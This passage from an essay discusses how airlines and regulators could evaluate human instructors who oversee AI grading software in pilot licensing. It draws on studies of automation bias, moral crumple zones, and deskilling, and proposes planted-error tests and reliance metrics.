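*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that promising human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the overseers.

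Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when a complex system they hardly controlled fails, which protects the system and its makers. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused much more on the pilots' errors than on a design that left them to take over suddenly in conditions they had rarely practised.

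An instructor could end up in the same position. The airline buys the software, the vendor sets its tolerances, a manager schedules the next crew to arrive in a minute, and the instructor signs. If the pilot later has an accident, the instructor is the easiest of them to identify, by the signature. Unclear responsibility may also affect the grading. In the Greek experiment, teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility accounted for more than half of the extra deference to its harsh marks. Someone who feels the AI is responsible for the grade has less reason to check it.

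The critics are right about rules that require only a signature, but the experiments don't support the stronger claim that people can't oversee AI at all. When the dermatologists had been right and the AI gave them wrong advice, they kept their answer about two-thirds of the time. They changed nearly five times as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Their performance also varied with the material they were shown, which suggests that designers can improve it.

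Specialists in aviation human factors, the study of how people work with machines, take roughly that position. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) concedes that policies on human oversight are "unlikely to be enough" and sets out detailed requirements in eight areas, from design to the readiness of the organisation. Green would let an agency rely on human oversight if it could first show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and if the public could review that evidence. An airline could gather the evidence with its own instructors. Reviewing it would fall to the regulator, which could ask to see the results before accepting the tool.

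### Testing the overseers

The most direct test is to plant errors. Airport security already does this with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts. An airline could do the same with the recorded sessions it uses for concordance exercises, attaching a wrong AI proposal to some of them. At least half of the wrong proposals should be wrong passes. Planting errors in a live check would be a bad idea, because an instructor who missed one would put a false result on a real pilot's record.

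Planted errors are better for judging the tool and its screen than for judging individual instructors. An instructor who catches 80% of wrong proposals would still miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. But if 60 of 100 instructors accept the same wrong pass, that suggests a problem with the product, and the airline could change the display and test it with another group.

The raw override rate is misleading, though airlines will be tempted to use it because their software already logs overrides. In the dermatology study, there were 219 cases in which either the doctor's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The doctors declined to follow the AI in 92 of these cases, and the AI had been right in 61 of those 92. Encouraging those doctors to override more often would mostly have led to more mistakes.

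Chanda and colleagues measured two rates, both about 64% in their study. Relative AI reliance is the share of people's wrong initial answers that they corrected when the AI was right, and relative self-reliance is the share of their right initial answers that they kept when the AI was wrong. Low AI reliance means people ignore good advice, and low self-reliance means they give in to bad advice. For licensing, self-reliance matters more when the software proposes a pass. Measuring either rate requires a grade entered before the AI's verdict and someone who knows the correct answer, which is another reason to use the recorded sessions.

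Practice without AI protects the skill people need to overrule it. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods with the software switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that some shift in skills is harmless as long as people can still recognise when the software is wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

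Airlines can follow this advice more easily than hospitals. They already measure how closely instructors agree with an expert grade, so they could run one exercise a year without the software and see whether agreement falls. They need to record a baseline before the software arrives, because the Polish researchers had to reconstruct theirs from old records and still can't say how much of the fall was due to AI.
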